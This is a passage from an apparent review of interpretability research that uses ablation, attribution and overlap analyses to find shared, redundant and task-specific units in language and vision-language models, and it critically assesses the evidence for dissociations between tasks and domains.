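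Another part comes from what they call anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP neuron that responds to it subtracts 0.7. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3. This is the component's net contribution after the rest of the network has responded, so the ablation is accurate here and the direct effect of 1.0 overstates the contribution.

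McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that work in a similar way. These heads normally suppress tokens that other heads are about to copy, and they account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed. The backup heads rely on a different mechanism.

Layers often correct one another even in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates that successive layers make to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's update tended to reverse part of the one before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring updates was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing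 a unit may therefore also remove a correction that would have cancelled some of its output. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so these corrections can't explain the backups in that model.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding important heads than it might seem, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and still stand out when repair is partial, as it usually is. But self-repair can still mislead research on dissociations, which compares the sizes of two losses. Suppose a head contributes equally to tasks A and B, but only A has a backup. Removing the head would impair B and spare A, so the head would look specific to B although both tasks use it. To check for this, researchers could freeze the later components at their original outputs and see whether the difference between the tasks remains.

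### Cooperation and cancellation

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues (2026) measured redundancy and synergy for all 45 pairs of ten heads in GPT-2 small, again on a task in which the model must name the right person. Heads with the same role, such as two name movers, were mostly redundant. The most synergistic pair was an induction head and a head that steers attention away from the repeated name. This fits the idea that units can replace each other when they do the same job, but not when they perform successive steps of a computation.

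Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for cooperation between heads in their activity rather than in ablation results. They recorded how strongly each head responded as a model wrote 100 tokens, then calculated synergy, the information that pairs of heads carried jointly but not separately. Synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers. Ablating them changed the model's output more than ablating heads in random order did. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads did.

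However, the random heads came from the whole network, so the greater damage may partly reflect the importance of the middle layers. Joint information, like correlated activity, can be present without later layers using it.

Even a single unit can have effects that offset each other. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, traced the routes from each neuron to the output of small image networks. One neuron was highly active on pictures of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3", because its large positive and negative effects along 16,384 routes through the next two layers nearly cancelled. Removing such a neuron would have little effect on that digit, but removing it together with some of the neurons on the positive routes might have a large effect.

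### Shapley values in practice

For a network of *n* units, the Shapley value of unit *i* is

φᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

The sum runs over every set *S* of other units, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size. The value includes the contributions of redundant units, which single removals would miss. But a large network has far too many sets to test, so researchers estimate the value by sampling random orders of the units.

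Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, did this for an image network with 17,216 filters, each of which scans an image for one pattern. They stopped removing filters in a given order once too few were left for the network to function, and concentrated their samples on filters near the boundary of the top 100. Each shortcut reduced the computation about tenfold. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

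In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the approach, which they call multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis, to the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each layer of this model has eight alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to two of them. They sampled 1,000 orders of the model's 256 experts, which requires up to 256,000 damaged versions of the model. The analysis took almost nine days on one graphics processor, even though an expert is a far larger unit than a neuron.

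One expert in an early layer was a hub. Removing it lowered average accuracy across arithmetic, language identification and factual recall by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. In the first six layers, the same experts tended to matter for every task. In later layers, the important experts were similar for tasks within a domain but differed sharply between domains.

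Dixit and colleagues also removed experts according to their importance for arithmetic and tested the model on school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 least important experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single highly important one. Accuracy fell to zero when they removed the top 40. They don't report how these removals affected language or factual recall, so the differences between domains suggest that some experts specialise but don't yet show a dissociation.

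Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values can't show whether units depend on each other or overlap, and they leave the analysis of pairs for later work. Mixtral's experts form a manageable 32,640 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs, so anyone looking for groups of neurons needs a way to choose candidates before testing them.

### Finding groups from millions of prompts

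Shilov and colleagues propose groups of neurons by finding those that repeatedly matter for the same texts. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical writing, plus about half a million chosen to cover material such as computer code and other languages. For each prompt, they calculated attribution scores at the last token and kept the five highest-scoring MLP neurons in each layer.

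Shilov and colleagues then linked neurons that often appeared together on these lists. Neurons that appear on many lists will often coincide by chance, so the researchers measured how far each joint count exceeded what the two neurons' separate frequencies would predict. If two neurons each appear on 1% of ten million lists, they should appear together about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 31. A count of 1,500 would be about 16 standard deviations above expectation. If each appears on 20% of the lists, they should coincide about 400,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 500, so a count of 401,000 would be only two standard deviations above expectation. The researchers kept links that were at least eight standard deviations above expectation.

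A community-detection algorithm called Leiden divided the resulting graph into groups of neurons with strong links to one another. Its resolution setting determines how finely it divides the graph, so they ran it at six settings and pooled the groups of up to 128 neurons. They tested these on another ten million prompts, in the layers that a group occupies or in any subset of them:

| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
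|---|---|---|
| The group is necessary | the group | at least 0.7 |
| The group is sufficient | all except the group and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
| The layers are necessary | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

The last test excludes trivial successes. If a prediction doesn't depend on the chosen layers at all, any group of neurons will seem sufficient.

The 17 always-on neurons are hubs, so they belong to no group and stay active in the sufficiency and layer tests. If the sufficiency test removed them too, a prediction might fail because they were missing, even though the group did everything specific to that prompt. If the layer test removed them, a layer could seem necessary only because it contains a hub. Keeping the hubs active avoids both problems, but "sufficient" then means only that the group is enough when combined with the always-on neurons, all the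 attention heads and every layer outside the test.

### Neurons that vote and neurons that don't

A group of six neurons promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 MLP neurons in the same layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

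Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts for which the group had passed the tests. As in the sufficiency test, they kept the other MLP neurons in those layers off.

| Neurons removed from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
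| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, yet removing only that neuron lowers performance by at most 0.01. The same is true of removing only the neuron in layer 5, but removing both lowers performance by 0.59. The interaction, calculated from performance, is therefore about −0.57 or lower, which indicates strong redundancy. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons with unequal influence support the same outcome.

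The group that copies words from earlier in the text works differently. It has seven neurons in four layers and can, for example, retrieve the file name "Delta.exe" to complete a later sentence. The neuron whose removal raised the divergence to 7.37 is in layer 23, and evidently none of the other six can replace it. But the other MLP neurons in those layers were also turned off in this test, and some of them might compensate for its loss in the intact model. The figure therefore shows how much the group depends on that neuron, but not what removing it would do to the whole model.

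### How much the groups explain

At least one group passed all three tests, in at least one layer, on 10.3% of the new prompts. The share falls to 8.7% if a group must account for four or more layers and to 3.3% for twelve or more. In the earlier comparison of scoring methods, which used fewer prompts, groups with shuffled members passed on about 3%, probably because there are many groups and combinations of layers to try on each prompt. The excess over chance, about seven percentage points, is clear evidence that real groups exist, but most predictions remain unexplained.

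Most of the groups also have modest functions. A language model classified 42% of them as completing common phrases such as "each other" and 20% as mainly adjusting the probability of particular tokens. Grammar accounted for only 3% of the groups but 15% of the explained prompts. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, accounted for about 3% of the explained prompts.

Some of the limits come from the method, which examines only the last token and so misses neurons that act earlier in the text. It also leaves attention heads out of the groups. At each resolution a neuron can belong to only one group, even if several functions use it. Rare behaviours may not appear often enough to form a group. The method can find redundant neurons that are active together, as in the "an" group, but it is likely to miss dormant backups, which have low attribution scores until another unit fails.

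The tests also don't establish dissociations. Shilov and colleagues tested a group only on prompts where at least one of its neurons was among the five most influential in its layer. Of the prompts on which the full "an" group passed, 99.7% ended in "an", which suggests a narrow function. To show that removing a group spares other abilities, they would need to measure the damage on prompts where the group should play no part.

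## Separating shared units from task-specific units

Shilov and colleagues first found groups of neurons and then worked out what each group did. Other researchers start with named tasks, such as translation or answering medical questions, and compare the units that matter most for each. They exclude the units that every task seems to use, because ablating those could hide more selective effects.

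### Intersecting and subtracting lists

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Score every unit on each task.
2. List the highest-scoring units for each task, such as the top 0.5%.
3. Find the units that are on every list. These are the shared units.
4. Subtract the shared units from each list.
5. Ablate what remains of one list.
6. Test the model on every task, using new questions.

In this invented example, there are three tasks and seven units:

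| Task | Top units | After subtracting shared units | On no other list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2, 5, 6 | 6 |
| Translation | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7 | 7 |

Unit 1 is the only unit shared by all the tasks. Subtracting it leaves three units on the law list, but two of them are also on another list. Adding tasks increases the number of ways units can be partly shared. With seven tasks, 64 combinations of lists include the law list. Apart from the law list alone and all seven lists together, 62 of these combinations describe partly shared units, which the subtraction leaves in place.

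Partial sharing occurs in real models. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for neurons tied to one kind of fact and reports that some serve several kinds, including kinds that are barely related. Deactivating the neurons for one kind of fact sometimes improved the model's answers about another, so researchers should look for gains as well as losses.

### An earlier division by language

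*Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) zeroed task-specific neurons in models including Llama-2-7b and Bloom-7b1. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) classified MLP neurons by how many languages, rather than tasks, shared them. They gave the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B the same question in ten languages and recorded which neurons had a positive activation at the last token. They called a neuron "all-shared" if it was active in all ten languages, "partial-shared" if in two to nine, and "specific" if in only one. Most neurons were active in none of the ten languages.

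They then zeroed each kind of neuron and tested the model on XNLI, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Neurons zeroed | Share of all neurons | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8% | 41.8% |
| All-shared | 9.9% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| Partial-shared | 10.3% | 52.9% | 40.4% |
| Specific | 3.1% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
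| Random | 15% | 53.1% | 41.8% |
| Random | 75% | 36.0% | 28.7% |

The comparison favours the all-shared neurons, the only ones that seem to matter much. Every all-shared neuron is active in the language being tested, but on average only a tenth of the specific neurons are, and zeroing a neuron that is already close to zero changes little. In any one language, the all-shared lesion silenced about 30 times as many active neurons as the specific lesion.

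The size of the drop is also misleading. Guessing among three answers would give about 33%, so a score of 3.5% means the model had mostly stopped giving any of the three. Removing 75% of all neurons at random eliminates about three quarters of the all-shared neurons but did less damage than removing only the all-shared ones. The remaining quarter of the all-shared neurons may have been enough for the model to keep answering in the right form.

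Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron kept the same classification across all the questions in a task. A neuron that is active in all ten languages for one question may be inactive for the next, so these neurons aren't hubs in the usual sense.

### Seven models and seven tasks

Onami and colleagues applied the full procedure to seven models. Three of their tasks used multiple-choice questions on Chinese, US and Swiss law (LexEval, LexGLUE and LEXam). The others were GSM8K, medical questions (MedQA), physical common sense (PIQA) and translation (WMT19). Each task's list contained the top 0.5% of units.

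Ablating a task's full list almost always cut accuracy on that task to nearly zero. The effect on the other tasks varied by model:

| Model | Units on each list | Shared by all seven tasks | Shared portion of list | Tasks that fail after ablation of one full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% | Nearly all |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% | Nearly all |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% | Mainly the source task |
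| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7% | Mainly the source task |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% | Mainly the source task |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% | Nearly all, except with the GSM8K and LexGLUE lists |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% | Nearly all, except with the GSM8K list |

After subtracting the shared units from each task's list, Onami and colleagues found that ablating the remaining units mainly impaired that task in every model, not just in Qwen3-8B. They conclude that all seven models contain task-specific units.

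The lists certainly overlap more than they would by chance. If they were random, a given unit would have a 0.005⁷ chance of being on all seven, and a model with a million units would have about 10⁻¹⁰ shared units on average. But this only shows that the rankings are related. Scoring against a zero reference makes such overlap likely, whether or not the tasks need the units.

In Llama-3.1-8B, many of the shared units may help direct attention, while more of the task-specific units seem to be MLP neurons. Before the subtraction, the highest-scoring units were mostly numbers in the attention queries and keys, in roughly the first two thirds of the network. After it, the remaining units for four of the tasks were concentrated in the middle MLP layers. The Gemma models don't show this contrast, since their top units were mostly in the middle MLP layers even before the subtraction.

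### High scores without necessity

In Gemma-3-12B, the 1,310 shared units are the ones that appear in all seven task lists. When Onami and colleagues ablated the GSM8K list, they therefore removed every shared unit along with about 8,000 others, yet the other six tasks were largely unaffected. Those tasks can't have needed the shared units, even though the units ranked in the top 0.5% for each of them.

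The same puzzle is clearer in Llama-3.1-8B. Each of its task lists has 5,570 units, 2,055 of which appear in every list. Ablating the GSM8K list left performance on the other tasks intact, while ablating the MedQA list ruined performance on nearly all of them. Neither the number of ablated units nor the shared units alone can explain this difference, since both were the same in the two ablations.

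The other 3,515 units on the MedQA list can't explain it on their own either, because removing only those units mainly impaired MedQA. Translation, for example, survived the loss of either group alone but failed when both were removed. This is the pattern of redundancy, here between two groups of units instead of two single units.

However, the two groups may do different jobs. Losing either group alone may not be enough to change the answer, as with the attention heads of Qwen-VL 7B.

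In the two Qwen3 models, ablating a full list at the 0.5% level never clearly spared the other tasks, so the shared units might be essential in those models. The study did not ablate the shared units alone, which would have been the most direct test.

### Problems with the baselines

Some intact models scored so low on a task that it is hard to judge whether a lesion spared it. PIQA offers two options, so guessing would give 50%, but Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.76% and GPT-OSS-20B scored 11.21%. Both models must often have failed to answer in the expected form. A lesion could lower Gemma-4-E4B's score by at most 0.76 percentage points, so it is meaningless to call PIQA spared in that model. GPT-OSS-20B also scored only 6.24% on LexEval and 5.04% on MedQA.

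These are two of the three models in which the full lists looked selective, which leaves Gemma-3-12B as the most reliable example. Even its scores are unstable. Ablating random units raised its accuracy on LexEval from 28.5% to 51.6% and lowered its accuracy on LEXam from 39.8% to 7.4%. Changes this large from random ablation probably reflect the form of the answers more than legal knowledge. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options would avoid much of this problem.

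### How the threshold and the tasks define "shared"

Onami and colleagues tried three thresholds and focused on 0.5% because task-specific effects were clearest there. Choosing a threshold by its results makes the pattern look stronger than it would at a threshold fixed in advance. At the 0.3% threshold, they report selective effects for only seven of the 49 model-task combinations.

Two of those seven were LEXam and PIQA in Qwen3-8B. Ablating about 3,300 units for either task impaired that task and largely spared the others, even without subtracting the shared units. In the same model, ablating the top 0.5% of units ruined performance on nearly every task. A smaller lesion can therefore have much the same effect as subtracting the shared units.

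Removing the same percentage of units also damages some models more than others. Accuracy began to fall when the researchers removed between 10 and 100 of the top-ranked units in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only at around 1,000 in Gemma-4-E4B and Olmo-3-7B.

With a much looser threshold, most of the listed units look shared. Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, ranked the MLP neurons of Llama-3.2-3B by the size of their activations on each of three tasks and kept the top 40% in each layer. About 60% of the neurons on each list were on all three lists, compared with about 16% expected if the lists were random. But a neuron in the top 40% may have little influence on the output, and the researchers didn't test the shared neurons by removing them separately.

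The choice of tasks matters as much as the threshold, since adding a task can only reduce the number of units that appear on every list. GPT-OSS-20B has no shared units, but this may be due to PIQA alone, because the PIQA list has almost no units in common with the others. The PIQA list is also suspect because ablating its units raised the model's PIQA score from 11% to 23%, so they aren't units that the model needs for the task. The legal lists in GPT-OSS-20B overlap substantially with those for GSM8K and MedQA, so the model might well have shared units if PIQA were left out.

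Similar tasks have the opposite effect. In the three models with selective full lists, ablating the list for one legal task tended to weakly impair the other two legal tasks. If all seven tasks had been legal, the analysis would have counted the units they have in common as shared and subtracted them. Whether a unit is classified as legal or general can therefore depend on which tasks a study includes.

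### Separating culture from language

Other researchers subtract one specific kind of unit from another. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) asked whether a model has, for example, neurons for German culture that aren't just neurons for the German language. They compared six languages and their associated cultures in four models.

For each MLP neuron, they measured how often its activation was positive in each language. They divided these six frequencies by their sum, to give proportions *p*ₖ, and calculated the entropy:

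*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Persian tokens and 3% of tokens in each of the other five languages. Dividing each rate by the sum of all six gives 0.80 for Persian and 0.04 for each of the others, so the neuron's entropy is about 0.82. A neuron equally active in all six languages has an entropy of ln 6, about 1.79. The researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

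They found language neurons this way using Wikipedia, then culture neurons using texts such as proverbs, idioms, poems and statements about social values. Subtracting each language's neurons from those of its culture left "pure" culture neurons, which made up 56.7% of culture neurons on average.

In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing only the pure culture neurons raised perplexity about 76.3% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons. The rise was mostly confined to texts from the same culture, and zeroing equal numbers of random neurons had a negligible effect. These results are good evidence that the neurons distinguish one set of texts from another.

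The experiment gives much weaker support for a separation between culture and language. Namazifard and Galke measured perplexity only on the cultural texts. To show that removing the neurons for German culture spares the German language, they would also have to test the model on ordinary German text. The cultural texts also differ from Wikipedia in style. A neuron that responds to informal German could easily be classified as a pure culture neuron, because encyclopedia articles would rarely activate it.

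Namazifard and Galke found no pure culture neuron common to all six cultures and take this as a sign that models represent each culture separately. But their method selects neurons with low entropy, which nearly guarantees this result. A neuron that is equally active for all six cultures has the highest possible entropy, so the method excludes such hubs before anyone can test what they do.

### Fifteen overlap groups

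A finer division treats partly shared neurons as a separate group. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) studied two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on four tasks that used the same images. The models answered questions about a picture, read text in it, wrote a caption for it, and picked the matching caption from 50 candidates.

For each task, the researchers found the attention heads that mattered most and replaced the output of each with the average output of the other heads. They gave an MLP neuron a high score if this replacement reduced the neuron's contribution to the correct answer. They then listed the top 1% of neurons for each task and grouped the neurons by the exact combination of lists they were on. Four lists give 15 groups, including four for neurons on only one list and one for neurons on all four.

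The table shows how much suppressing one group of units reduced accuracy (or the equivalent score), as a percentage of the intact model's score. Each cell gives LLaVA first and Qwen second.

| Group suppressed | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On that task's list only | 5.9 / 14.8 | 6.5 / 9.2 | 6.2 / 7.4 | 2.7 / 1.8 |
| On all four lists | 1.4 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 5.3 | 1.2 / 1.0 |
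| Most damaging group on two or three lists | 10.7 / 26.0 | 9.8 / 12.5 | 14.3 / 16.1 | 6.3 / 3.4 |
| Random neurons, as many as in the row above | 0.2 / 1.3 | 0.8 / 1.7 | −1.1 / 2.3 | 0.1 / 0.4 |

The greatest damage always came from suppressing a group of neurons on two or three of the four lists, including the one for question answering, rather than the group on all four. This is direct evidence that the number of tasks on which a neuron ranks highly is a poor guide to how much the model's performance depends on it.

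However, the groups differ in size, and the group on all four lists is among the small ones, so its neurons could still be the most important individually. The scoring method may also miss some hubs, because a neuron scores zero if its output stays the same when the chosen heads change.

Suppressing the single-list groups produced a modest double dissociation. In LLaVA, suppressing the neurons found only on the reading list lowered the reading score by 6.5% and raised the captioning score by 0.4%. Suppressing those found only on the captioning list lowered the captioning score by 6.2% and raised the reading score by 2.0%. Qwen had the same pattern, with losses of 9.2% and 7.4%. The researchers didn't test the partly shared groups on tasks outside their own combination, so it isn't clear whether those groups are selective.

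The models also differ in how the losses from suppressing each group separately compare with the loss from suppressing them all together. For question answering in Qwen, the separate losses for the eight groups on that task's list sum to 64%, but suppressing the whole list lowered the score by only 36.5%. Some groups therefore probably depend on one another. In LLaVA, the separate losses sum to 22.6%, slightly less than the 27.3% from suppressing the whole list.

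The group of neurons that appears to matter most can also depend on the test images, even when the task is the same. Many of the images contained writing, and suppressing the neurons shared by the question, reading and caption lists harmed captioning most. When Wang, Hu and Jiang covered the writing, the loss from suppressing this group in LLaVA fell from 14.3% to 4.4%, while the loss from suppressing the neurons on only the question and caption lists rose from 5.0% to 11.0%.

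### Common neurons in text tasks

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested widely used neurons separately in text-only models. Its method, NeuronLLM, finds "good" neurons, which raise the probability of the right answer, and "bad" neurons, which lower it. The four tasks were classifying names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment, and answering common-sense questions.

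They call a neuron common if it is in the sets for more than one task, so it needn't be in all four. They then silenced good common neurons and doubled the output of bad ones, for a total of 100 neurons:

| Model | Names | Phrases | Sentiment | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 42.8% | 32.0% | 47.3% | 32.0% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 53.6% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 62.2% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 9.1% | 10.6% | 22.7% | 15.7% |

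The figures are drops in accuracy relative to the intact model. Intervening on 100 neurons chosen separately for each task lowered LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy by 35.2% to 66.9%. Intervening on the common neurons lowered accuracy on every task, by roughly two thirds to nine tenths as much. When Li, Pang and colleagues excluded the common neurons, intervening on the remaining ones mainly affected the task they were chosen for, with weaker effects on the others.

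This is better evidence for general-purpose neurons than any result in Onami and colleagues' study, because the common neurons were tested separately and their number was fixed. But doubling bad neurons pushes the model towards wrong answers, so the figures don't show what the model loses when the neurons are absent. All four tasks also required the model to choose among options labelled A to D, so the common neurons might help it pick a letter and have little to do with names, sentiment or common sense.

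A neuron common to several tasks also doesn't necessarily help with each of them. In experiments on LLaMA 2-7B, an intervention that improved common-sense answers could worsen sentiment judgements, and vice versa. A ranking that keeps only the most helpful neurons for each task will miss neurons that help with some tasks and hurt others.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies makes all the comparisons needed to explain why subtracting shared units restores selectivity. There are at least three possible explanations, which predict different results for task B when researchers ablate units from task A's list:

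| Units ablated | Every task needs the shared units | Only the size of the lesion matters | Shared units and the rest of the list are redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared units only | B fails | B is spared | B is spared |
| A's list without the shared units | B is spared | B is spared | B is spared |
| A's list without an equal number of other units | B fails | B is spared | B fails |
| A's full list | B fails | B fails | B fails |

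Onami and colleagues made only the comparisons in the second and fourth rows, which can't distinguish the explanations. Their random controls matched the full lists in size, and they report none for the shortened lists. In Qwen3-8B, the missing tests would ablate the 316 shared units alone, then a full list minus 316 other units. These 316 should match the shared units in layer and score, because leaving out unimportant units would hardly reduce the damage.

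Lesion size is an unlikely explanation in Qwen3-8B, where the subtraction shortens each list by only 6%, but the 0.3% results show that it can't be dismissed. The control is even more necessary in Llama-3.1-8B, where the subtraction shortens each list by 37%.

Li and Subramani split the lists of units for two tasks, A and B, into a shared core, units found only on A's list, and units found only on B's list. They compared the A-only set with a control set of equal capacity. They ran this test only on whole attention heads and MLP blocks because the shared core was nearly empty at the level of single neurons.

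A complete experiment would also ablate the B-only units to test for a double dissociation. If the shared units are hubs, ablating only those units should impair both tasks more than ablating matched units from either list does.

Finally, researchers could find the shared units using six tasks, then ablate them and test the model on a seventh. If the units serve a general purpose, performance on the seventh task should drop even though that task was not used to choose them. Repeating this with each task left out in turn would show how much the result depends on which tasks were originally selected.

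## Dissociations between language, reasoning and kinds of language failure

Besides subtracting lists, researchers can keep shared units out of a lesion by selecting units that respond differently to two kinds of input, such as sentences and nonsense, or plural and singular subjects. This method excludes units that respond equally to both, so the choice of comparison affects which hubs a study can find. That may be why studies of "language" lesions have reached nearly opposite results.

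### Language units that every task needs

Brain-imaging researchers find a person's language areas with a "localizer" that compares responses to sentences and to strings of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this comparison to 18 models and found language-selective units in all of them. They then ablated these units in ten models. Zeroing 0.125% of a model's units, which would be about 164 in Llama-3.1-8B, clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

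The selected units respond more to ordinary sentences than to equations or computer code, as the brain's language areas do. But the lesions don't reproduce what happens to patients with damage to those areas, who can often still do arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it can't do any task presented in words. Their language lesions are therefore not evidence of even a single dissociation between language and reasoning.

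They also adapted two other localizers. They looked for units for demanding reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic problems to easy ones, and units for social reasoning by comparing stories about people with false beliefs to stories about outdated photographs or maps. In each case they ablated the top 1% of units in ten models.

If the reasoning units serve demanding thought, removing them should lower performance most on the hardest mathematics questions. Only three models clearly showed this pattern. In four models, a similar test found that removing the social units lowered performance on questions about false beliefs more than removing random units did.

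Even the positive results are weak evidence of specialised units. Almost any damage tends to reduce performance on hard questions first, and random units are a poor control because removing them usually does little. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report the effect of each of these lesions only on its own benchmark, so the experiment couldn't have shown a double dissociation between mathematics and social reasoning. The negative results are hard to interpret too. The social localizer has only ten stories of each kind, which is enough to find the relevant regions in a person's brain but may be too few to rank more than 100,000 units reliably.

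### Two kinds of grammatical rule

Comparisons within language have produced clearer separations. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) compared rules like those of real languages with invented rules that no human language is thought to have. Real grammar is hierarchical, with words forming phrases that form larger phrases. The invented rules are linear, meaning that they depend only on counting words. One of them puts "doesn't" in a fixed position, so that "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" is correct and "a woman reads a chapter doesn't" is wrong.

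The researchers made three hierarchical and three linear grammars in English, Italian and Japanese. They gave six models ten labelled examples from a grammar, then asked whether a new sentence was correct. Using attribution patching, they found the 1% of units that mattered most for each grammar. A unit was one dimension of the output of an attention block or MLP. They pooled the units for the hierarchical grammars and, separately, those for the linear grammars. They cut the linear pool to the size of the hierarchical one in every layer, then replaced the units in one pool with their average values. As a further control, they used a random set of units of the same size in each layer.

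Ablating the hierarchical units lowered accuracy on hierarchical grammars more than ablating the linear units did, and the reverse was true for linear grammars. This is a true double dissociation because it compares two lesions of equal size on each task, and a different lesion does more damage on each. It held in English and Italian for four of the six models (Mistral 7B, Qwen 2 1.5B, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters). Llama 2 7B and the smallest Qwen model didn't show it, and the results in Japanese were inconsistent.

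The function of the two sets of units is less clear. In every hierarchical grammar, the researchers made the incorrect sentences by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model can reject that sentence based only on the order of "chapter" and "a", without using any hierarchy. The dissociation may therefore be between familiar word order and arbitrary rules learned from ten examples.

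Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced the English words with invented ones to test whether familiarity explained the result. Ablating the units identified using real English still selectively impaired judgements of the hierarchical nonsense sentences, so the units don't depend on familiar vocabulary. But the models were closer to chance on these sentences, and ablating the linear units was less selective.

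### Shared units for agreement

Within ordinary grammar, some rules seem to share units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared grammatical and ungrammatical versions of sentences for 67 phenomena. The lists of top units were stable, with 63% to 95% overlap between lists made from two halves of a phenomenon's sentences.

Several phenomena involve agreement, in which one word changes its form to match another ("these dishes", "the actress stands", "Katherine can't help herself"). The lists of units for different types of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, while the lists for agreement and for other phenomena overlapped by 6% to 8%. About 1% would overlap by chance. In a Gemma model, agreement units also overlapped between languages, and across 57 languages the overlap was greater for pairs with similar syntax.

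One control weakens the claim that these units are specific to agreement. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others that changed a sentence's meaning but kept it grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, more than the units for other kinds of syntax did. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any change of word.

The ablations don't show whether different types of agreement depend on the same units. Zeroing the top 1% of units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new sentences of the same kind by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma. But the researchers didn't ablate the units for one type of agreement and test the model on another, so the evidence for shared units comes from the overlap between the lists identified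 for each type. If the model relies on the shared units for both types, ablating the units for determiner-noun agreement ("these dishes") should also impair subject-verb agreement ("the actress stands") but have little effect on unrelated rules.

### Four domains in six large models

Han and colleagues made this kind of crossed test on a much larger scale. They chose 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain:

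- **Language** (8 tasks) covers agreement, word endings and categories of words.
- **Formal reasoning** (20 tasks) covers arithmetic, logic and the output of short computer programs.
- **Physical reasoning** (9 tasks) includes predicting whether an object will float, break or melt.
- **Social reasoning** (9 tasks) includes inferring what people feel, want or believe.

Every question has a closely matched alternative with a different answer. For example, the model must say how Ali feels after reading either "Ali just won the competition" or "Ali just lost the competition". The researchers studied six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each task, they listed the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model.

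The overlap between two tasks' lists of neurons (neurons on both divided by neurons on either) averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that sorted the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps largely reproduced the four domains.

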